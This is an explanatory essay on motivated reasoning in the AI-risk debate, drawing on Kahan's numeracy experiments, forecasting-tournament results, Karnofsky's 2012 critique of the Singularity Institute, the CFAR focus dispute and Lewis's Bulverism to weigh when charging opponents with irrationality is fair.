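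In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a difficult problem about the results of an experiment. In a similar problem with simpler numbers, 200 people who used a new skin cream got better and 100 got worse. Of those who didn't use it, 90 got better and 30 got worse. These results suggest that the cream does harm, because only 67% of those who used it got better, compared with 75% of those who didn't. Many people think it works, because 200 is more than 100 or more than 90.

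Some participants saw a table like this about a skin cream. Others saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for half the participants, so the correct answer was that the cream or the ban worked in one version and that it made things worse in the other. Everyone took a test of numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason carefully with numbers.

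59% of participants got the answer wrong. On the skin cream question, people who were better with numbers did better, and politics made no difference. On the gun ban question, people whose politics matched the correct answer were more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. The gap was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among people with high numeracy.

Kahan and colleagues argue that people check a result more carefully when they dislike it. Suppose the obvious but wrong reading of the table is that gun bans increase crime. A liberal with good mathematical skills has a motive to look again and finds the mistake, while an equally skilled conservative is happy with that reading and stops there. Kahan and colleagues add that this can serve a person's own interests, since one voter's opinion about guns has almost no effect on policy but may lose them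 friends.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that politics affects people's answers, but not that it affects skilled people more. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. Kahan and a colleague had blamed earlier failed replications on small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro's team first checked with one of the original researchers that their sample was representative enough.

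They found that people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. High numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the gap was about 19 points among the less numerate and only 2 among the more numerate. This is the reverse of Kahan's pattern, though the difference between the two gaps could have been due to chance. Stagnaro and colleagues list one earlier study that reproduced Kahan's result, six that failed to and three with mixed findings.

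The claim that clever people are more biased therefore looks doubtful. But Häggström's weaker claim still holds, because the more numerate participants were still more likely to get the answer right when they liked it. People's tendency to trust results that fitted their existing beliefs about the topic explains only part of this. When Stagnaro and colleagues allowed for those beliefs, the effect of politics fell only from 9.3 points to about 8.

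The difficulty of interpreting the evidence also seems to affect how biased people are. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, used a similar table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced political bias only slightly, while printing the percentages in the table reduced it a great deal. Evidence about the long-term dangers of AI rarely comes with the percentages already calculated, so people can easily interpret it to fit their hopes or fears.

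These experiments were about party politics, so they can't show which side of the AI debate is more biased. But researchers could adapt the method by showing people a table in which a new safety technique makes AI systems either more or less likely to deceive their users, with the headings swapped at random. If people worried about AI risk made many more mistakes when the technique worked than when it failed, and unworried people did about equally well either way, that would be evidence that the worried side is more biased. An equal gap on both sides would suggest that neither is more biased than the other.

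### Who has forecast AI more accurately?

A more direct test compares forecasts with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI far lower than AI experts did, so it is useful to know which group did better on questions about AI progress.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated it. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

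| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

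On each question, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, however, where both groups expected too much progress. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. These were different experts from the ones who forecast AI, but perhaps specialists in both fields expected more from their own technology than outsiders did, which made their forecasts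 more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate.

Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than if they had simply predicted that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. The sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly therefore worked well for most of these questions but badly for AI.

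The institute also checked whether individuals' accuracy was related to their estimates of long-term extinction risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results don't show that either side forecasts better. But with only 38 questions, many of them about other subjects, the test can't rule out a modest difference in skill.

Even if one side had clearly forecast AI progress better, it might still be wrong about extinction. The median sceptic in the institute's later eight-week debate already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important fields by 2100, but only a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe could happen only if AI became that capable. If the sceptic became certain that it would, and changed nothing else, the estimate would rise only to 0.13%. Most of the disagreement is about what such systems would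 do, which we can't learn from a mathematics test. Fast progress could raise the estimate more if it left people less time to make AI safe, but the sceptic would first have to accept that making it safe was likely to take a long time.

Waiting to see whether humanity survives won't help much either. In the tournament, the experts' median estimate of humanity's chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100 was 97%, and the superforecasters' was 99.62%, so survival until then would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.03 to 1. Extinction would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

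More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute has also started LEAP, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of very hard questions in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the organisers hope to identify the people who forecast AI progress best and see what else they believe. That could be more informative than the 2025 results, because it would test skill on AI in particular.

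### How selection can look like bias

The people who argue about AI in public are not a random sample, which can make a group look biased when it isn't. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% risk of catastrophe, and 500 equally capable people honestly estimate it. A hundred settle on each of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Those who say 1% start AI companies, those who say 40% become campaigners, and the rest find other work.

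AI founders and campaigners against AI estimated the risk first, and their estimates determined which job they took. A journalist who interviews them will therefore find that everyone with money in AI thinks the risk is tiny and everyone who campaigns against it thinks the risk is enormous. This pattern is not evidence that money or fear distorted their judgement.

The founders and campaigners still have a reason to doubt themselves, because each group in this example consists of the people who made the largest honest errors in one direction. Anyone who is much more or much less worried than other capable people should suspect that they may have made such an error, and move some way towards the middle. Real careers don't always fit this pattern. Hubinger, for example, is very worried but works at an AI company because he hopes to make its systems safer.

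Selection also affects the quality of the arguments people read. People who think AI may kill everyone have a strong reason to spend months writing about it, answering objections and raising money to pay others to do the same. Those who think the danger is negligible usually drop the subject after reading an article or two. The few who do write long attacks on the idea often have another motive, such as anger at its promoters, a political quarrel or the pleasure of mocking something they find absurd.

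Suppose 100 worried people and 100 unworried people could each write an excellent essay on AI risk. Fifty of the worried people do, but only two of the unworried people bother. Another 20 unworried people write careless, hostile essays because they dislike the other side. A reader who looks for sceptical essays will find 22, and 20 of them will be bad. The reader may decide that sceptics can't reason, even though both groups had the same number of people who could write a good essay.

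This difference in motivation doesn't show that the sceptics are right. The scientists who warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer were correct, even though they also had more reason to write about it than people who doubted them. The difference also isn't permanent. If fear of AI leads to laws that threaten companies' profits, the companies will have a reason to pay for careful replies, and readers will then have to allow for the companies' interests as well.

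## Is it condescending to explain the disagreement by irrationality?

People who accuse their opponents of irrationality about AI often have little evidence for it, since honest people who chose different careers can look just as biased as people who reasoned badly. Another objection is that the accusation wrongs a person even when the evidence for it is good, because it treats their view as a symptom of irrationality when they offered it as a claim.

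The philosopher P. F. Strawson described this kind of treatment in 1962. We usually treat other adults as people who can answer back, and we resent them when they insult us. But we can also take what Strawson called an objective attitude towards someone, as a doctor might towards a delirious patient, and think only about how to manage or cure them. He observed that we can talk and even negotiate with someone we see this way, but we can't reason with them.

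Accusing someone of an error need not be condescending. An engineer who shows a colleague a mistake in multiplying two probabilities expects the colleague to check the calculation. People can also be condescending without accusing anyone. Häggström (2025) describes friends who don't believe that AI threatens humanity but will discuss, for the sake of argument, what he should do if it does. He finds that they can hardly avoid sounding condescending, and he would much rather argue about whether the danger is real. He doesn't blame them. He thinks he would probably sound the same if a deeply religious friend feared that a sibling would burn in hell for a same-sex relationship and asked for his advice.

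### Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute

The best-known argument over whether people worried about AI overrate their own rationality took place in 2012. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked, wanted the first AI vastly more intelligent than humans to have goals that people could live with. Donors kept asking Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, about the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell didn't recommend it.

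Karnofsky began with the institute's arguments. He thought that releasing an AI to act on its own would probably end in disaster even if its designers had carefully proved it safe, because they would be betting the world on an untested theory. He preferred "tool" AI, which works like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He complained that the institute had hardly considered this option, and that its picture of the future was too specific to be likely.

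Karnofsky turned only after that to the institute's staff and supporters, who often wrote as if they were more rational than other people. He saw no good evidence that they were. He had read most of Yudkowsky's series of essays on rationality and agreed with nearly all of it, but pointed out that someone can write enjoyable essays about what makes a good basketball player without being able to play. He wanted to see successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations, but noted instead that the institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

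Karnofsky expected the belief in superior rationality to do harm. He wrote that when outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, its people often seemed to conclude that the outsiders were less rational. He thought the institute should have sharpened or re-examined the arguments instead. He also thought its people paid too much attention to those who already shared their assumptions.

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser (2012), maintained that the staff were generally more rational than most people, but admitted that they, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He also agreed that many of their arguments were vague. He quoted a writer who had tried to summarise Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Robin Hanson and "ended up with very little", even after guessing at what belonged in the gaps, and he said he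 knew the feeling.

But he rejected Karnofsky's standard of evidence. He argued that psychologists have found rationality to be only a weak predictor of success, and that inheriting a billion dollars is a more reliable way to succeed. Karnofsky answered that rationality was still a strong predictor among well-educated people whose basic needs were met, as most of the institute's supporters were. Muehlhauser also mentioned that readers of LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky founded, had outperformed every other group he knew of on a set of rationality tests. As one commenter pointed out, these tests mostly measure resistance to textbook biases, such as letting the number on a wheel of fortune influence an estimate, so someone can do well on them and still run an organisation badly.

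Karnofsky also accused people of irrationality by calling their belief in their own superiority wishful thinking. But he had already answered their arguments, he gave evidence that readers could check, and he explained what would change his mind. Before publishing, he showed a draft to Muehlhauser, who thought many of the complaints were correct.

Karnofsky's criticism of the institute's reasoning didn't settle whether the institute was right about AI, since it could have been overconfident about its own rationality and still have noticed a real danger. By 2016 he had come to regard the risks of advanced AI as a major priority. Muehlhauser thought companies would have an incentive to build AI agents, which act on their own, and companies have since worked hard to build them.

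### The dispute over the Center for Applied Rationality

Muehlhauser helped launch a separate organisation to teach rationality, partly because the institute's own staff needed to improve. That organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), is a nonprofit founded in 2012 by Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch. It runs workshops on how to think more clearly. In December 2016 Salamon announced that it would focus on people working to reduce existential risk, and especially on AI safety.

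Salamon didn't claim that every rational person would adopt CFAR's cause, though people may suspect an organisation that teaches rationality of thinking so. In *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* (2016), she wrote that everyone thinks they're right, including CFAR's staff, and that the staff were tempted to get everyone else to adopt their opinions. She said they would resist this and spread "general-purpose thinking skills, not our current opinions", because making AI safe is a research problem and nobody yet has opinions that would solve it if other people copied them. In a comment on Zolayvar's *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (2016), she suggested the formula "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and admitted that she hadn't found a clear way to say what she meant.

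Several people who objected to the change also thought AI safety was extremely important. They wanted CFAR to stay neutral so that it would attract people whom an explicit focus on AI might put off. One such person, commenting on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, was very sceptical of the institute's work on AI. They had really enjoyed a workshop, and had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from the institute. Another commenter, who shared Salamon's concern about AI, feared that participants would feel more pressure to accept the community's consensus without thinking it through.

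A lawyer who worked on homelessness and had been making modest annual donations to CFAR expected to stop. The lawyer thought that staff who worked and socialised mainly with people worried about AI would be tempted to develop and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported their cause. Students would then miss any better methods that led to other conclusions. The lawyer also worried that nobody would notice if CFAR failed. Anyone can check whether the world is getting warmer, but few people could judge whether CFAR was making AI safer, and if it trained all the best experts, they might be reluctant to criticise it.

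The blogger Ozy Brennan expressed a similar worry with an analogy, which commenters quote and discuss in *Ozy's thoughts on CFAR's mission statement*. Brennan imagined a version of CFAR devoted to deworming, the treatment of people in poor countries for parasitic worms. Even if knowing how to read a scientific study is an important part of being rational, this CFAR might avoid teaching it. Or the staff might teach it, notice that students became less enthusiastic about deworming, and conclude that learning to read studies makes people more irrational.

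The staff in Brennan's example judge reasoning by whether it reaches their own conclusion. If they treat every student's doubt about deworming as a failure of teaching, no number of doubting students could show them that they were wrong.

Defenders of the change replied that deworming was a poor comparison, because deworming tablets are a cheap treatment that already exists. Nobody knew how to make AI safe, they argued, so people working on it had a special need to think better. This explains why an AI safety group would want to teach rationality, but it doesn't explain what would stop the group from choosing the wrong lessons. Another defender said that if CFAR couldn't avoid a mistake as elementary as the one Brennan described, it would fail even if it hadn't adopted a cause. That is too optimistic, since people who can spot an elementary mistake in someone else's work often miss it in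 their own.

Other defenses were stronger. Staff who already cared most about AI wouldn't have become neutral by keeping quiet about it, and one former donor had withheld money for years because they doubted that CFAR was really neutral. A shared cause could also help people coordinate, because they could make plans that relied on one another's commitment. Anybody who wanted a neutral organisation could start one.

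Salamon answered with promises about how CFAR would treat its students. In *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (2016), she said CFAR would try to give them all the information they would want, even if the staff thought some of it would mislead them. It would also try to introduce them to skilled thinkers with any viewpoint, and avoid methods that would work less well if the students understood them. One commenter compared this to a social democrat who, when a libertarian friend asks about a government policy, shares all the evidence she has, including the evidence against her own position.

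These are good rules for avoiding condescension because they let students judge for themselves. The argument in December 2016 didn't settle whether CFAR followed them, since people were mostly predicting how CFAR's incentives would affect its behavior. Everything that had happened by then was consistent with both the donor's fear and Salamon's promises.

### Explaining a mistake before finding one

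In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for the fallacy of assuming that a view is wrong and then explaining why someone holds it. He named it after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In Lewis's story, Bulver was five when he heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anybody.

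Lewis also imagined a man who believes he has a lot of money in the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, we have to do the sums. The man's wishes matter only if he got the sums wrong, in which case they may help to explain the mistake. In the same way, an engineer's shares in an AI company can explain a mistake in her safety argument only if the argument contains one.

Motives do matter when we have to take someone's word. Suppose we think an AI system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and an independent tester would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 20% if it were dangerous. If she calls it safe, our probability that it is safe should rise to 83%. An engineer with shares in the company that built it might call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% if it were dangerous, so his word should raise our probability only to 51%. But if he gives us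 a test we can run ourselves, his shares have no effect on the result.

Most people can't check the technical arguments about AI, so they have good reason to ask what the experts stand to gain. But if they treat the answer as proof that an expert is wrong, they commit Bulver's fallacy. An expert who owns shares in an AI company could be right that its system is safe, just as an independent tester could be.

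### Why the other side looks biased

The psychologist Lee Ross thought that people readily see their opponents as irrational because of what he called naive realism. He and Andrew Ward described it as a person's assumptions that they see the world as it is, that other reasonable people with the same information should agree with them, and that anyone who still disagrees must be lazy, irrational or biased.

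We easily forget that other people don't know what we know. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a student at Stanford, illustrated this by asking people to tap the rhythms of well-known songs on a table and estimate how many listeners would recognise. They expected about half, but listeners identified only 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocking. Someone who has thought about AI for ten years may likewise believe they have given a complete argument when a newcomer has heard only a few disconnected claims. The writer who struggled to summarise Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson may have had the same problem as the listeners.

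Ross also worked with Emily Pronin and Daniel Lin on what they called the bias blind spot. In 2002 they reported that Stanford students considered themselves less prone than the average American to a range of biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. In another experiment, students compared themselves with their fellow students on good and bad qualities, and then read that people tend to rate themselves too favourably. Only 24% accepted that this tendency had affected their own ratings, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

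The blind spot extends beyond students. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues found in 2015 that only one of 661 American adults considered themselves more biased than the average person.

Pronin's explanation is that we judge other people's bias by what they say and do, but look for our own by examining our thoughts. Since we mostly don't notice our biases, we find none and conclude that we are objective. So an AI executive who sincerely finds no greed in his reasons has learned little about whether he is biased, and the same is true of a campaigner who finds no wish to be proved right in her reasons.

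These experiments weren't about AI, and they don't show which accusations of bias are false. The impression that an opponent is biased may be correct, but it is weak evidence by itself, because we should expect some people to see bias in their opponents even when there is none.

Accusations of bias can also make a dispute worse. In experiments that Kathleen Kennedy and Pronin published in 2008, people who saw an opponent as biased responded more aggressively, and those who responded aggressively then looked more biased to others. Two sides could keep provoking each other this way even if both started with honest opinions.

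### Should people stop talking about bias?

Matthew Barnett thinks the debate would go better if people focused on facts and values. He argues that supporters of fast AI development have psychological reasons to play down the risks, while people who want a slowdown have reasons to play down the benefits. Since both the risks and the benefits could be very large, he sees no compelling reason to assume that one side is much more prone to denial.

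Barnett allows that the people pushing hardest for fast progress are probably the ones least worried about the danger. This could lead to the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups could each build a dangerous system, and nine decide that it is too risky, the most optimistic group may build it anyway. But Barnett points out that the most worried people might also delay AI's benefits for everyone. Which possibility is worse depends on whether fast progress is good, and the two sides disagree about that. He therefore prefers to ask how much risk fast development adds, and how much its benefits are worth.

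This is good advice for most arguments, though it doesn't follow that both sides are equally biased. A casino owner and a regular gambler both have motives to misjudge the odds, but one may misjudge them far more than the other.

A researcher who spent years studying cognitive biases agrees that accusing one side of motivated reasoning could polarise the debate, but thinks that keeping quiet also does harm. The researcher thinks motivated reasoning is everywhere, has large effects and mostly goes unnoticed. If people believe that it explains much of the disagreement but won't say so, the public discussion leaves out one of their main reasons for discounting what others say. The researcher suggests that people who raise the issue always mention their own side's motives too. For people worried about AI, these include loyalty to friends and the wish to be proved right after taking a public position.

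The researcher still suspects that the bias is stronger on the optimistic side. Most people who fear AI also love technology, and the researcher feels a strong temptation to overrate arguments for safety, because a successful AI might save family and friends from disease and death. But the evidence for this temptation comes from introspection, which Pronin's experiments suggest is an unreliable guide to one's own biases.

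### Tests for a fair charge

A critic can fairly call someone irrational if three conditions hold. The critic identifies a specific error, such as a step in an argument that doesn't follow. The evidence for the error is independent of the conclusion in dispute, so "you disagree with me about AI" doesn't count. And the critic applies the same standard to people on their own side.

Consider a charge from the sceptical camp. *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007) contains a list of points in dispute between someone who took superintelligent AI seriously and a critic. One entry is the charge that "Singularitarians are religious cultists", complete with an end of the world, superhuman beings and an escape from the body. (Singularitarians were people who expected superintelligence and wanted to make its arrival go well.)

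The charge doesn't identify a faulty step in anyone's argument. Its evidence, belief in superhuman beings, isn't independent either, because those beings are the AI systems whose possibility is in dispute. If they are possible, believing in them isn't a symptom of anything. The same standard would also count against many optimists, as the comparison with millennialism did. The entry just before it is much more useful because it records that the critic thought superintelligence less likely within 25, 50 or 1,000 years. Two people can use evidence to argue about that without diagnosing each other.

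In the worried camp, Karnofsky saw an attitude at the Singularity Institute that outsiders rejected its arguments because those outsiders were less rational. This explanation also doesn't identify a specific error. The tests on which LessWrong readers did well are at least independent of anyone's opinion about AI. But they compared groups, and a high average among LessWrong readers doesn't show whether Karnofsky, or a professor who had studied AI for thirty years, had made a mistake. Muehlhauser's admission that he and his colleagues overestimated themselves partly meets the third condition.

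Elsewhere in his reply, Muehlhauser did much better. He described a common argument, that people could avoid the danger by building tools instead of agents, and objected that agents are more powerful, so even if six teams build only tools, a seventh may build an agent. He added that Karnofsky had not made this mistake. Readers who had made it could see what to reconsider or, if they disagreed, explain why the seventh team wouldn't matter.

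A charge of irrationality that passes these tests can still sound insulting. Yudkowsky posted a list of ten "obvious" reasons why advanced AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. One reader admired most of the list but thought the word "obvious" implied that everyone who disagreed was a moron. Another replied that people who take offence at that will probably resent any refutation. Both could be right, but Yudkowsky could have left the word out without weakening his argument.

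### Is it kinder to blame values?

Explaining a disagreement by different values isn't always kinder than explaining it by irrationality, though it can seem more respectful because it allows everyone to be rational. Telling a campaigner that she wants a pause because she doesn't care about people dying of cancer accuses her of something much worse than overestimating the chance of catastrophe. Campaigners make the same kind of accusation when they say that people who want to build AI quickly don't care whether everyone dies. When Dan Hendrycks warns that some utilitarians might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful machines, he accuses them of something most people would find more shameful than a mistake in reasoning.

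Such accusations also need evidence, because a choice alone doesn't reveal a person's values. Saying someone "only" wants AI because he cares about himself is another form of Bulverism, since it explains his conclusion without checking whether his forecast is right.

Explaining a disagreement by values can also end a conversation too early. The donor who objected to CFAR's new focus noticed that a lawyer working on homelessness preferred a general approach, while mathematicians and engineers working on AI preferred a specialised one. The donor attributed this disagreement to "differences in personal identity" and saw no good way to resolve it. This explanation was even-handed and insulted no one, but the two sides also disagreed about whether specialising would make CFAR's teaching worse, and evidence could have helped with that question.

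Muehlhauser handled values more carefully in part of his reply to Karnofsky. He said he was appealing to people who care about both present and future generations, and had different things to say to those who don't care about future people. This let readers see which values the argument required and decide whether to accept them. But he also predicted that many readers would put existential risk first once they had corrected for scope neglect. Some readers who disagreed may have been ignoring the numbers, but others may have thought about them carefully and still cared more about people now alive, and Muehlhauser would have had to ask them to find out.
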